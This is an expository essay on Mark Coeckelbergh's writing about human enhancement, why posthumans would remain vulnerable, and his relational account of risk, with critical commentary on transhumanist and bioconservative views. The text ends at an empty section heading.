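# Mark Coeckelbergh on human enhancement and vulnerability: Human Being @ Risk (2013)

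## The enhancement debate that Coeckelbergh entered

Mark Coeckelbergh (born 1975) is a Belgian philosopher of technology who teaches at the University of Vienna and writes mostly on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. While at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, he published two works on vulnerability, our openness to harm, and on what happens to it when people use technology to reduce it. The first, *Vulnerable Cyborgs* (2011), is a nine-page paper in a special issue on minds and machines of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Blackford 2013). The second, *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), is a ten-chapter book in Springer's series Philosophy of Engineering and Technology.

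In the paper, Coeckelbergh asks only whether advocates of radical enhancement could, even in principle, achieve invulnerability, supposing that they aim at it. Invulnerability here means complete freedom from the possibility of harm. His answer is no. In the book, he keeps that answer and adds a theory of risk as a permanent feature of human existence, then an ethics and a politics. According to Branchesi's (2014) review of *Human Being @ Risk*, the book discusses posthumans, possible future beings whose capacities greatly exceed ours, in chapter 6, after the chapters on what vulnerability is and how cultures deal with it.

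Human enhancement means using technology to improve the capacities of healthy people rather than to treat illness. Examples include a healthy student taking a drug to concentrate for longer, or doctors engineering resistance to HIV into a healthy person's cells. A much more speculative example is copying a mind from the brain into a computer, which enthusiasts call uploading.

The boundary with medicine is less firm than the definition suggests. In a chapter for Lucivero and Vedder's *Beyond Therapy v. Enhancement?* (2013), Coeckelbergh counts bicycles, glasses, smartphones and even fire and the wheel as everyday enhancements. He also points out that ordinary medicine has already lengthened our lives. Some advocates drop the boundary altogether. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* adopts a 2007 definition by Sarah Chan and John Harris, on which an enhancement is "any intervention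 which increases our general capabilities for human flourishing". Vaccines and memory implants both fit this definition, so anyone who accepts vaccines needs a reason to refuse memory implants.

*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a volume edited by Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, describes two opposing camps. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and disease, and should be free to transform themselves quite radically. Bioconservatives want to protect human nature from far-reaching enhancement.

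### The transhumanist case

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005), a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case against ageing through a story about a planet ruled by a dragon that demands ten thousand people every evening. Nobody can hurt the dragon, so society organises itself around it. The king builds a railway to carry the victims, who are always old, to the dragon's mountain. Clerks keep track of whose turn it is, scholars study the dragon's scales, and orators say that being eaten by it is part of being human. The tribute rises to a hundred thousand people a day. Then a scholar shows that a new composite material can pierce a scale, and engineers calculate that a large enough missile made of it would pierce the dragon's armour. A group of engineers and scholars asks the king for money to build one, but he is away fighting a tiger that has killed one farmer, and the petition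 gets lost.

When the king finally holds a public hearing, his adviser on morality says it is a blessing that life is finite. A small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back, and the crowd sides with him. Twelve years later, shortly before the missile launch, a young clerk begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it. The king refuses because he is afraid of rousing the dragon. The missile strikes and the dragon falls. The clerk turns out to be the boy from the hearing, and the king asks in a broken voice why they started so late.

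The dragon stands for ageing. In a moral at the end, Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, that our situation with ageing is ethically the same, and that we therefore have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants to extend the health-span, the part of life that people spend healthy and vigorous, because extra years of sickness would be pointless. He also considers the task urgent, since by his count about seventy people die for each minute of delay.

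The fable is persuasive as an attack on complacency, since people who believe they have found a meaning in death may simply have got used to it. Whether it proves its conclusion depends on the second premise, which has a weakness because a dragon attacks from outside, whereas ageing is something our own bodies do. Coeckelbergh targets this weakness, and the subtitle of his paper, "Learning to Live with our Dragons", is a reply to Bostrom. But the difference doesn't settle much by itself, because a tumour also grows from a person's own cells, and that is no reason to leave it untreated.

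Max More, one of the early theorists of transhumanism, addressed his complaint to nature. He read *A Letter to Mother Nature* at a conference in California in 1999 and posted it again in 2009. He politely thanks her for language, reason and a long life span, then tells her that she did a poor job in many ways, leaving us vulnerable to disease and damage and making us age and die just as we begin to attain wisdom. He announces seven amendments to the human constitution. Under the first, people will "remove our expiration date" and each decide how long to live. Later amendments would give us new senses, a larger memory, mastery over our genes and bodies that are no longer purely biological. More uses the joke to make a serious argument that the state in which evolution happened to leave the human body is no evidence that this state is good for the people who live in it. Bostrom adds elsewhere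 that human limitations are so familiar that we often fail to notice them.

Transhumanists often turn to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil for a forecast of how all this might happen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls the present human body "version 1.0", which is frail and can fail in many ways. In a Q&A on the book's website, he describes nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel in the bloodstream, destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. Billions of them would also scan the brain from inside its capillaries, so that people could back up their minds and run the backups on much faster hardware. He extrapolates from exponential trends in computing to predict that the Singularity will come in 2045, after which unenhanced people will no longer be able to follow technical progress.

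Parts of his timetable have proved wrong. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and make it possible to overcome most major diseases, which did not happen. This matters little to the debate with Coeckelbergh, who assumes for the sake of argument that the technology works and asks what would follow.

The transhumanist argument that seems hardest to answer appeals to the duties to do good and not to harm, and needs no forecast. In *Getting better all the time*, an essay presenting his book *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), John Harris cites David Baltimore's laboratory at Caltech, which was trying to engineer resistance to HIV and cancer into human cells. Such resistance goes beyond what is normal for our species, but Harris sees no reason why that should count against it. He argues that withholding it leaves other people more vulnerable to harm and so violates both duties. *Disability,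 Enhancement and the Harm-Benefit Continuum* (Bortolotti and Harris, 2006) generalizes the point. It places people on a single scale from harmed to benefited, so that the duty to enhance is the same as the duty not to disable, and binding unless there is a weightier reason against it. A critic can still hold that failing to give someone a benefit is a lesser wrong than injuring her. But the critic must then explain where harm ends and missing benefit begins, which is hard to do for resistance to cancer.

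These writers promise less than invulnerability. Kurzweil comes closest in *Human Body Version 2.0*, where he writes of new bodily systems "without susceptibility to breakdown, disease, and aging". Yet in *The Singularity Is Near* he distinguishes living as long as we want from living forever, and in *Reinventing humanity* he expects every wave of progress to bring new perils. More disclaims any "state of final perfection". Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* denies that the movement believes in a future free of dangers.

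In his paper, Coeckelbergh writes only that transhumanist visions "appear to aim" at invulnerability, and he notes that Bostrom often speaks of life extension instead. He still maintains that even the modest versions are an exceptionally hostile response to human vulnerability. Perhaps they are, but one can be hostile to harm without believing it can be abolished, and an argument that refutes the aim of eliminating harm may not apply to the aim of reducing it.

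### The bioconservative case

In *Where Is the Human?*, a review essay on Coeckelbergh's book and one other, Van Den Eede (2014) names Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel as leading bioconservatives. On his account, they both believe that something in human beings has a value of its own, apart from technology, and deserves protection, but they disagree about what it is.

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share. If some people acquire a different nature, he argues, the basis for treating everyone as equals weakens.

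In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about the child whose parents choose her genes. She can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't do that with her genome. He fears that she will no longer see herself as the undivided author of her own life, and that she and the people who designed her will not relate as equals. Harris, who quotes him at length, replies that nobody asks small children for consent to vaccination either, and that parents who decline to enhance a child also decide for her without asking. The vaccination example does little against opponents who accept medicine and object only to going further. The second reply is better, but it doesn't address what troubles Habermas most, which is that another person *intended* the child to be like this.

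Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) to the wish for mastery itself. He argues that talents are partly gifts, and that people who know they owe their talents to luck have a reason to share the proceeds with the less lucky. More summarizes this kind of position as a plea to accept the "giftedness" of human nature and a worry about losing humility, responsibility and solidarity, and he attributes it to fear of the unknown. That seems too hasty, because the point about solidarity is a definite, testable claim about why the fortunate should help insure everyone else.

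All three have to draw a line between treatment and enhancement. As Van Den Eede observes, people who accept technology for curing disease but reject "deep" enhancement must explain exactly where one turns into the other.

### Why Coeckelbergh joins neither side

Coeckelbergh doesn't think that an appeal to human nature can draw that line. He borrows a phrase from the twentieth-century German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who held that humans are "artificial by nature". According to Plessner, a human being lives in her body, as an animal does, but can also look at her own life from outside. Because of this, no way of living fits her naturally, and she has to make one out of tools, clothes and customs.

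Coeckelbergh introduces the idea with a "perhaps". If it is right, bioconservatives have no natural humanity, complete without technology, to defend, and the remaining question is how to shape what we become. According to Van Den Eede, the book also argues that bioconservatives rely on a philosophical tradition that always praised human self-improvement, and that they fail to show how transhumanism differs in kind from that tradition. He quotes Coeckelbergh's concession that there is "no a priori reason why we should not change human being".

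So far, Coeckelbergh's position resembles Harris's. Rubin (2008), in a critical review of Harris's *Enhancing Evolution*, finds nearly the same idea there, that enhancing ourselves is just what human beings do. Coeckelbergh and Harris disagree about how much freedom this gives us. According to Branchesi, Coeckelbergh holds in chapter 2 of *Human Being @ Risk* that technology has always changed human beings, but that this does not make every change possible. He therefore speaks of "human being", something that changes, where others speak of "human nature".

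His reason, given in the chapter for Lucivero and Vedder, is that both camps talk about the body as a thing we have. He complains that they treat it as a sort of robot, which one side wants to upgrade and the other wants to leave as God or evolution made it. But we also *are* our bodies. Someone who wears glasses normally looks through them and forgets them, and an artificial limb can come to feel like part of oneself. A technology of this kind changes the person who chose it, including how she experiences the world, so the designer is not separate from what is being designed. The result also depends on society and culture, and Coeckelbergh thinks much of it is beyond anyone's full control. He would like both camps to ask who wants enhancement, who would benefit, and what sort of economy goes with it.

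This criticism is too sweeping as a description of the whole debate. Habermas, for example, uses Plessner's own distinction between being a body and having one to argue against genetic design. The criticism has more force against talk of mere upgrades, but it leaves open which redesigns are impossible, and Coeckelbergh needs a separate argument about vulnerability to settle that. He argues that technologies which protect people against some harms expose them to others, so enhancement changes how humans or posthumans can be harmed but never ends their vulnerability. He concludes that we should ask which vulnerabilities we want and what we want to become.

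## Why posthumans would still be vulnerable

In the 2011 paper, Coeckelbergh asks whether posthumans could be invulnerable and puts off the question of whether that would be desirable, so he doesn't have to argue that vulnerability is good for us. To rule out invulnerability, he has to show that every posthuman would be vulnerable, however good the technology became. Listing dangers that would probably persist isn't enough to show this.

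Coeckelbergh spends much of the paper listing eight sources of vulnerability, which he admits overlap. He adds that the same points apply to people today when we compare them with our early ancestors.

### Eight sources of vulnerability

Coeckelbergh begins with physical threats, where he expects transhumanists to agree with him. Other posthumans could attack a posthuman, and a flood or an earthquake could kill her. Enhancement might make her immune to today's viruses, but he thinks new diseases would take their place. In the history of medicine, he writes, at least one new disease escapes our control for every disease that new technology helps to prevent or cure. Protective measures can also create new threats. Antibiotics lead to resistant bacteria, and new airport security measures protect passengers from terrorists but might damage their health. Borrowing the category of "existential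 risks" from Bostrom, he also lists several catastrophes, some of which could wipe out posthumans too: the misuse of nanotechnology or nuclear technology, ecological destruction, and a superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than ours) that takes over and annihilates humankind.

Posthumans would also extend themselves with far more information technology than we do, so a fault in the technology would be a fault in them. Under the heading of material and immaterial vulnerability, Coeckelbergh argues that there would be death and disease, in the form of computer viruses, even in the "infosphere", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for the environment of information. A life in software would still depend on hardware. In his chapter for Lucivero and Vedder, Coeckelbergh points out that the internet needs physical infrastructure, so people who rely on it can suffer from both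 software and hardware failures.

Computer viruses are a poor example of something unavoidable, though. Programmers can write software together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a cautious posthuman could refuse to run anything else. This would work despite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which rules out only a general method for determining how every possible program will behave. Some exposure would remain, because such a proof covers only what the specification mentions and assumes that the hardware works, but the argument would then rest on hardware rather than viruses.

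The third source of vulnerability is the body. Coeckelbergh cites George Lakoff, Mark Johnson and others in cognitive science, who argue that a mind can develop and function only by interacting with its environment. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1988 that machines need bodies to achieve true artificial intelligence. Even Kurzweil gives uploaded minds a body, because so much of our thinking is about physical needs and desires, though Coeckelbergh finds this reason superficial. A virtual body could suffer virtual violence, and nobody knows what nanobots in the blood would do to us. Coeckelbergh could reach his conclusion with less theory, because an uploaded mind would have to run on some machine, and a fire can destroy that machine whether or not it counts as a body.

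To explain what he calls metaphysical vulnerability, Coeckelbergh draws on Democritus, the Greek philosopher who held that atoms last forever but the things they compose do not. If posthumans consist of smaller parts, whether particles or bits, those parts can separate. Some philosophers prefer to think of a thing as a node in a network of relations. On that view, death would mean disconnection or deletion, which posthumans could also suffer.

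Coeckelbergh can conclude that posthumans would be destructible, but not that they would all die. Suppose a posthuman has a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed in her first century, and the risk halves with each century that follows. Her total risk would never exceed one in five hundred, so she would probably live forever, even though she could be destroyed at any moment. Physics may not allow this. Physicists have sketched ways in which minds might survive indefinitely, but we can't tell from atomism whether any of them would work.

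Awareness is the next source of vulnerability. People can fall ill and die, and they can also suffer from knowing this, which Coeckelbergh calls second-order vulnerability. A woman who learns that she carries the gene for a fatal disease may spend twenty years without symptoms dreading it, while an animal with a similar gene would suffer only from the disease. He thinks posthumans could escape second-order vulnerability only by giving up the higher form of consciousness that makes it possible, and that no transhumanist would seriously consider this.

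Posthumans might be able to understand their danger without suffering from the knowledge. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) suggests that "gradients of pleasure" might do for some minds what the scale from pleasure to pain does for ours. Such a mind would register a danger as a drop from bliss to slightly less bliss, and would act on it without anguish. Nobody knows whether such a mind is possible, and Bostrom takes no firm stand on it. But if it is, second-order vulnerability comes from the way human minds happen to work. Coeckelbergh partly avoids this objection by speaking only of posthumans whose consciousness is "not too dissimilar to ours". He also leaves out that knowing about a danger can help someone avoid it.

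Social life exposes us to what other people say and do. Coeckelbergh thinks that only complete isolation, without any communication, would end this exposure, and even the hermits in Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island* keep in touch with their predecessors through writing. Engineers might give posthumans calmer emotions, but he expects that posthumans would lose a lot as a result, because a being with less capacity for sadness may also have less capacity for joy.

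Caring about things makes us vulnerable in a similar way. Here Coeckelbergh draws on *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum's book about luck and ethics in Greek thought. If a woman loves her children, her dog and the house she grew up in, her happiness depends on things she doesn't control. The Stoics, an ancient school of philosophers, recognized this dependence and tried to end it by not caring about external things. Emotional enhancement might make posthumans better at this than any Stoic was. But Coeckelbergh replies that a being that cared about nothing outside itself, not even other posthumans, would be odd to call "posthuman", since the "human" in the word would have lost its meaning. If enhancement only fine-tuned our emotions, posthumans would still care about things and would keep most of this vulnerability.

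This is probably the best argument in the paper, because it doesn't depend on pain. If one of the blissful minds loves a friend and the friend dies, it has lost something it cared about, even if its bliss dips only slightly. It could avoid such losses by not caring, but Bostrom doesn't want that. He lists responding to other people with appropriate feeling among the capacities he hopes to see enhanced, and the 170-year-old posthuman he imagines is always ready to feel with people in misfortune. A Stoic might object that she values her own virtue, which no misfortune can take from her, but she can still die, for instance by drowning.

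### The argument in steps

Coeckelbergh brings all this together under the heading of relational vulnerability. Posthumans would live in a web of dependencies, and each dependency is a way for harm to reach them. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. If a being depends on something for its existence or well-being, and that thing can fail, then the being can suffer harm.
2. Every posthuman would depend on a body or a machine, and on its surroundings, and all of these can fail.
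3. A posthuman with a consciousness like ours would know this and could suffer from knowing it.
4. A posthuman who lived with others, or cared about anything outside herself, would depend on those people and things too.
5. So every posthuman would remain open to harm.
6. Only a being that depended on nothing, and existed in absolute isolation, could be invulnerable.

Coeckelbergh doesn't state the condition in step 1 that the thing depended on can fail, but he needs it, because nobody is at risk from depending on something perfectly reliable. Step 5 follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Steps 3 and 4 add kinds of harm that better hardware wouldn't prevent.

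Steps 1, 3 and 4 rest mainly on what it is to depend on something, to be aware of a danger and to care, so we can assess them before the technology exists. Step 2 is a claim about the physical world, but it is so general that it is hard to doubt.

By contrast, Coeckelbergh generalises from history when he claims that a new disease appears for every one we cure and that protective technologies often create new threats. The future could be different. He gives no count of diseases, and a count wouldn't help him much, since a rare new infection doesn't cancel out the benefit of curing a common one. Antibiotic resistance is a real problem, but it can't show that every future protection will have a comparable drawback.

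Steps 1 to 5 of Coeckelbergh's argument don't depend on this history. Without it, though, they show only that a posthuman's risk of harm would be greater than zero, and they would be just as sound if that risk were one in ten billion.

Coeckelbergh concludes from step 6 that the invulnerable being would be "a particularly strange kind of god", one that could hardly stir religious feelings in anyone. He adds that it couldn't have created the world or set it in motion, since either would give it a relation to the world, and that it is hard to see how we could know that it existed. He rules out more than his argument requires. An invulnerable being must be independent of the world, but it could still act on the world, as Aristotle's first mover moves everything else and is moved by nothing. This doesn't help transhumanists, however, since their posthumans would consist of matter and need energy.

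### The reply about modest aims

Coeckelbergh expects transhumanists to say that they never aimed for invulnerability. He asks why we should transcend the human if the project has nothing to do with it. He allows that they could choose less ambitious goals, such as more health and less suffering, and thinks Harris has done so. But they would still be trying to make people less vulnerable. He therefore thinks that the limits he describes still matter to them, and that they should say how invulnerable they want us to become, and to what.

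Coeckelbergh's question is easy to answer. People would like to live longer in good health, and they can want this without wanting to be indestructible. Bostrom mentions air bags as a sign that they do want it, and nobody refuses an air bag because people sometimes die in cars that have them. A woman who lives to 800 still dies, but she has had 720 more years than a woman who dies at 80, and those years are no less valuable because her life eventually ends.

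Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, reported the biologist Steven Austad's estimate of how long people would live if they stopped ageing but could still die of other causes. Austad assumed that they would die at the rate of today's 11-year-olds, who are past the dangerous illnesses of early childhood and far from those of old age, and calculated an average life of 1,200 years. If the rate stays constant, about one person in 1,200 dies each year, half are dead after some 830 years, and hardly anyone reaches 10,000. Such people would be vulnerable every day of their lives, as Coeckelbergh argues, and they would live about fifteen times as long as we do.

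Part of Coeckelbergh's reply still holds. Calling people "less vulnerable" is vague unless we say what they are less vulnerable to, and a measure that lowers one risk may raise another. Harris himself wonders how people with such long lives ahead of them would feel about taking risks. If they became terrified of crossing the road, their second-order vulnerability would clearly have grown while their first-order vulnerability shrank.

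For someone with modest aims, though, this is good advice and no reason to stop. To make it an objection, Coeckelbergh would have to show that the new vulnerabilities are always at least as bad as the old ones. He seems to believe this, since he writes that even an overall reduction of vulnerability "is bound to fail", and in the chapter for Lucivero and Vedder he says that a posthuman future will bring "different, but not less vulnerabilities". But steps 1 to 5 don't support a claim about total vulnerability, so that claim has to rest on the generalisations from history. He also concedes in the paper that we could make posthumans less vulnerable in particular areas, as long as we remember that vulnerability may increase in others.

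### Whether anyone wanted invulnerability

In his 2008 essay, published three years before the paper, Bostrom briefly considers the objection that a sense of vulnerability, dependence and limitedness can add to the value of a life or help someone grow as a person. He replies that a posthuman "could be vulnerable, dependent, and limited", and adds that posthumans might also be able to grow morally without such prompts.

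Bostrom's claim that a posthuman could be vulnerable follows from his definition, which counts someone as posthuman if they have at least one greatly enhanced capacity among health-span, cognition and emotion. A man who stayed vigorous for 500 years would qualify even if his memory and temper were ordinary and he could still break his neck. Coeckelbergh goes further than Bostrom by arguing that all posthumans would be vulnerable, but Bostrom had no reason to deny this.

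Harris had been more explicit. In a part of his lecture headed "Immortality Is Not Invulnerability", he says that accidents, infectious diseases, wars and domestic violence would still kill "immortals". He suggests that new threats such as HIV/AIDS may increase human vulnerability over time, and he mentions bacteria that resist antibiotics. Harris, an advocate of enhancement, was therefore using one of Coeckelbergh's examples nine years before him, and didn't regard it as a reason to oppose longer lives.

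Transhumanists and their allies are partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Harris uses "immortality" for everything from modest life extension to indefinite survival. *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality* questions whether it is reasonable to use one word for such different things, especially when his immortals can die. Transhumanist imagery adds to the confusion. Coeckelbergh finds something Gnostic in it, and talk of uploading does sound like the hope of followers of the ancient Gnostic religious movements to leave the material world behind.

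Yet Coeckelbergh also reads more into the imagery than is there. In his chapter for Lucivero and Vedder, he drops the paper's cautious "appear to aim" and writes that transhumanists think we should "eradicate human vulnerability", citing Bostrom's fable as an example. But the dragon in the fable stands for ageing, and the kingdom still faces other dangers, such as tigers, after the dragon dies. The paper's argument is easier to defend because he asks there what follows *if* transhumanists aim at invulnerability.

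### Heels and dragons

Coeckelbergh ends by comparing posthumans to Achilles, the hero of Greek myth who was invulnerable except for his heel and died when an arrow struck him there. Posthumans, however, would have many weak spots and would create new ones with each new technology. He also compares them to us, since we fight against our vulnerability but have to live with it. The Achilles comparison suits steps 1 to 5 well. Those steps don't establish how vulnerable posthumans would be, and a soldier with one weak spot is still much safer than one without armour.

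Coeckelbergh rejects the dragon in Bostrom's fable as a metaphor because it makes vulnerability look like an external danger, unrelated to what we are. He thinks vulnerability belongs to us as beings who depend on others, use technology and don't last. He therefore describes us as "at once the heel and the arrow, the hero and the dragon".

This is convincing about some vulnerabilities but much less so about others. A woman who could no longer care about anyone would have lost a large part of herself, so the vulnerability that comes with caring does seem to be part of what we are. Ageing seems different. Bostrom imagines going to bed knowing that a scientist will disable the ageing process in his cells overnight. He writes that he might worry about not waking up because the procedure went wrong, but not because it succeeded. If ageing were part of him in the way that caring is, he should worry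 about success too.

Coeckelbergh closes with an idea about caring that he takes from Nussbaum. We can find joy and meaning only in the dependencies that can also hurt or even destroy us, and he expects this to be as true of posthumans as it is of us.

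## Risk as a relation between people and their world

In the 2011 paper, Coeckelbergh lists dangers that posthumans would still face, but he doesn't explain what a risk is. He explains it in *Human Being @ Risk*, and the explanation changes how he thinks we should judge technologies.

Coeckelbergh starts by rejecting two common views of risk. In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review in *Human Studies*, Lemmens (2014) says people usually treat risk either as an objective feature of the world and of human nature, or as a matter of how we perceive and experience it. Suppose a village lies behind a dike that has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and the flood would kill 500 people. An engineer with the objective view multiplies the numbers and reports a risk of 0.05 deaths a year on average. A psychologist with the subjective view asks the villagers how worried they are. Newcomers may lie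 awake whenever it rains, while families who have always lived there never think about the water.

Van Den Eede reports Coeckelbergh's complaint that pure measurement leaves out what people experience. Studying only the experience is no better, since a villager who never worried would still drown. According to the book's abstract, both views assume a strict separation between people and their world. Coeckelbergh instead locates risk in the relation between them. The water threatens the villagers because they sleep below it, can't breathe in it and have homes and families to lose, but it doesn't threaten the ducks.

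An engineer could accept that risk is a relation between people and their world and still measure it. Chocolate poisons dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, so its toxicity is a relation between a substance and an animal, but vets still measure it in milligrams per kilogram. Disaster researchers also count the people who live on a flood plain and assess how well their houses would withstand a flood. Coeckelbergh therefore needs to say more about what kind of relation risk is, and he turns to Martin Heidegger to do so.

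### Being-at-risk

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Heidegger argued that a person is involved in the world from the start, using tools and dealing with other people, rather than being first a mind that then makes contact with a world of objects. She only sometimes steps back to look at the things around her. He called this involvement being-in-the-world. Coeckelbergh adds, in a sentence that Van Den Eede quotes, that it "is always a being-at-risk".

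Anyone living a life has something that can go wrong. A carpenter at work has a thumb near the hammer, a customer who may not pay and a reputation that one bad staircase could ruin. A better hammer may reduce one of these risks, but she can't be a carpenter with nothing at stake. In the Dutch-language press release *Maakt technologie minder kwetsbaar?* (Universiteit Twente, 2013), Coeckelbergh describes existence itself as a "being-exposed-to" and says our attempts to make new shields keep creating new Achilles heels.

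He also borrows Heidegger's distinction between fear of some definite thing and anxiety about one's existence as a whole. Lemmens explains that, for Coeckelbergh, we fear particular risks and also face a "vulnerability Angst" that comes with being-at-risk. A woman who finds a lump is afraid of cancer. A clear scan ends that fear, but she still knows that something will go wrong with her body one day, and this knowledge is part of what Coeckelbergh means by second-order vulnerability.

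Unlike Heidegger, Coeckelbergh holds that human existence has been technological from the start, an idea he shares with Plessner. Here he draws on postphenomenology, whose philosophers, including Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, study how particular technologies shape what people experience and do. In one of their cases, an ultrasound scan in pregnancy shows parents a fetus that may have a defect, and so makes them responsible for a decision. They may be able to get a heart problem treated early, but they may also make a choice they regret for the rest of their lives, a risk that couples who had to wait for the birth did not face.

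This kind of change is a vulnerability transformation, in which technology or culture alters the ways someone can be harmed. Coeckelbergh thinks of whole cultures as collections of strategies for protecting fragile lives, an idea that Lemmens compares to the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's description of culture as a kind of immune system. These strategies can have effects far from where people apply them. Olson (2013), in *Review of Mark Coeckelbergh’s Human Being @ Risk*, cites several of the book's examples, including industrialization, which led to climate change.

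Blackford thinks the core argument doesn't need Heidegger. He is right about the claim that every technology leaves us open to harm, because the paper contains a simpler argument for it. Heidegger and the postphenomenologists matter more for the claim that technology also changes the person who has to judge it.

### Which vulnerabilities do we want?

Coeckelbergh wants us to ask which transformations of human vulnerability we want. He calls this inquiry a normative anthropology because it concerns what human beings should become as well as what they are. People who assess a new technology usually ask instead whether its risks are acceptable, and bioconservatives ask whether it threatens human nature.

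On Branchesi's account, Coeckelbergh wants us to look first at how technology has already changed human vulnerability, then compare how we are at risk today with how we were in the past, and only then evaluate the changes. Van Den Eede adds that Coeckelbergh doesn't want to make vulnerability the foundation of ethics. People can't deduce from their vulnerability whether they should, say, accept more surveillance in return for less crime. They have to compare being exposed to surveillance with being exposed to crime.

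Van Den Eede doubts that such comparisons often take place, because we usually start to act through a technology before we can tell what it does to us. We therefore make most decisions about what we become without debate. Coeckelbergh partly concedes this. In a sentence that Olson quotes, he limits the debate to changes we can imagine and have the power to make, but he doesn't say how many those are.

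### A patient with a monitor

The book's example from health care shows what the comparison might involve. An 82-year-old woman with a weak heart who lives alone might collapse in her kitchen and lie there until a neighbour notices that her curtains are still closed. If an ambulance takes her to an unfamiliar hospital, a doctor may give her a drug she is allergic to, because her file is in another town. A sensor on her chest would alert a nurse within minutes, and an electronic record would let the doctor look up the allergy. Coeckelbergh grants that such technology makes patients less vulnerable in many ways.

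But she now depends on the sensor, the network and the record. A flat battery can silence the alarm, and an attack on the hospital's computers can lock the doctor out of the record. Her neighbour may have stopped looking at the curtains. Coeckelbergh calls this dependence "cyborg vulnerability" because the technology has become part of how she stays alive.

He also worries that information technology encourages medical staff to treat the body as an object, and hospitals to organise themselves like factory assembly lines. For example, a nurse monitoring forty patients on a screen may efficiently correct one woman's abnormal heart rate without learning that she stopped eating after her sister died. Finally, connecting patients to monitoring technology can leave them more isolated. A nurse who visited the woman every week to take her pulse would also talk with her, but nobody needs to visit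 once a sensor takes it.

Of these three effects, dependence is the hardest to avoid. A spare battery reduces it, but anyone who relies on a device can suffer when it fails. The assembly line and the isolation depend on what the hospital does with the time it saves. It could still send the nurse to visit and let her spend the whole hour talking. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that technology brings new harms whatever we do. But it does show that the sensor can't be judged by its failure rate alone, since a sensor that never failed could still leave its wearer lonely. Some patients would accept loneliness in exchange for safety, while others would rather risk relying on the neighbour.

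### Judging from the inside

Lemmens explains why Coeckelbergh thinks we have no fixed list of values to check each technology against, which makes it harder to choose. Coeckelbergh holds that the ways we live with technology shape our ends, whereas the usual picture treats technologies as neutral means to ends people already have. In his view, when we change our vulnerabilities we also change the values by which we evaluate the change, so we cannot judge technology from a point outside it.

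The history of anaesthesia seems to illustrate this. Before surgeons began to use ether in the 1840s, patients had to endure agony to have an operation, and some doctors thought that pain helped them recover. Today a surgeon who withheld an anaesthetic without good reason would lose her licence. But it is hard to explain why people welcomed ether unless they already thought that agony was bad. The technology changed what they could reasonably demand, but at least one of their values existed before it and persisted afterwards.

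Coeckelbergh's claim is more plausible for technologies that affect what people care about. A widow who is offered a drug that prevents grief, for example, may be horrified at the thought of not missing her husband. If she takes it, she may say sincerely that she is better off and can't understand what worried her. We could trust her earlier judgement or her later one, but we can't ask a version of her influenced by neither grief nor the drug. This doesn't make the two judgements equally good, and Olson objects that Coeckelbergh gives no standard for choosing between such outcomes.

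Coeckelbergh recommends relying on imagination and emotion instead of a standard. Here he follows Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, both former students of Heidegger. Jonas thought we often learn what we value by imagining its loss, and Anders warned that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. Coeckelbergh accepts that enhancement might change our emotions too, but thinks we should consult the ones we have now.

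Coeckelbergh's main exercise here is a reading of Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island* (2005). Daniel, a comedian in our time, joins a sect that promises immortality through cloning. Some two thousand years later, his successors live alone behind fences, reading his life story and adding comments. They need almost no food, meet nobody and feel very little. One finally leaves his compound with his dog to look for something more, but doesn't find happiness outside either.

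In *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero* (2015), a later reply to critics, Coeckelbergh says he used the book to ask whether we should reduce emotional vulnerability, and concluded that human vulnerability has "a complex ecological and holistic structure". In other words, our vulnerabilities are connected, like species in a forest, and removing one affects the rest. Daniel's successors are safe from heartbreak, but the changes that protect them also removed their reasons to seek each other's company. Lemmens reports that such exercises lead Coeckelbergh to think that invulnerability is not even desirable. He had put off the question of its desirability in the 2011 paper.

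Blackford calls the reading perceptive and wonders whether the novel is really transhumanist. The novel is weak evidence about the future, since its clones are joyless only because Houellebecq made them so. Bostrom imagines a posthuman who is affectionate and having a wonderful time. A novel is better at helping readers find out what they would miss, but those readers live with today's technology, and on Coeckelbergh's own account their descendants might see it differently.

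### Politics and skill

In chapter 8, Coeckelbergh treats politics as another strategy against vulnerability. The clearest model is Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people submit to a ruler because they fear each other. Coeckelbergh argues that new technologies raise new problems for freedom, justice and the line between public and private life, and he draws on Hobbes, John Rawls, Hannah Arendt and Nussbaum to discuss them. An implant that sends data to a hospital, for example, makes it harder to say where a patient's private life begins. He concludes that enhancement is a public matter, so citizens should debate it. Lemmens particularly likes the idea that vulnerability is always shared because people live in common environments, but he regrets that the chapter leaves out recent thinkers on the left, such as Giorgio Agamben and Jacques Rancière.

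Chapter 9 is about coping with vulnerability as an art, in the old sense of a skilled craft. Coeckelbergh thinks ethics itself is partly such a craft, so he refuses to separate it sharply from aesthetics. People learn to live with risk through practice. Their skill doesn't eliminate the risk, and a list of rules is little help without experience. Styles of coping differ between cultures, and the Stoics and Epicureans each had their own. He also extends the idea beyond human beings to the environments they share with other creatures.

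### What Lemmens finds missing

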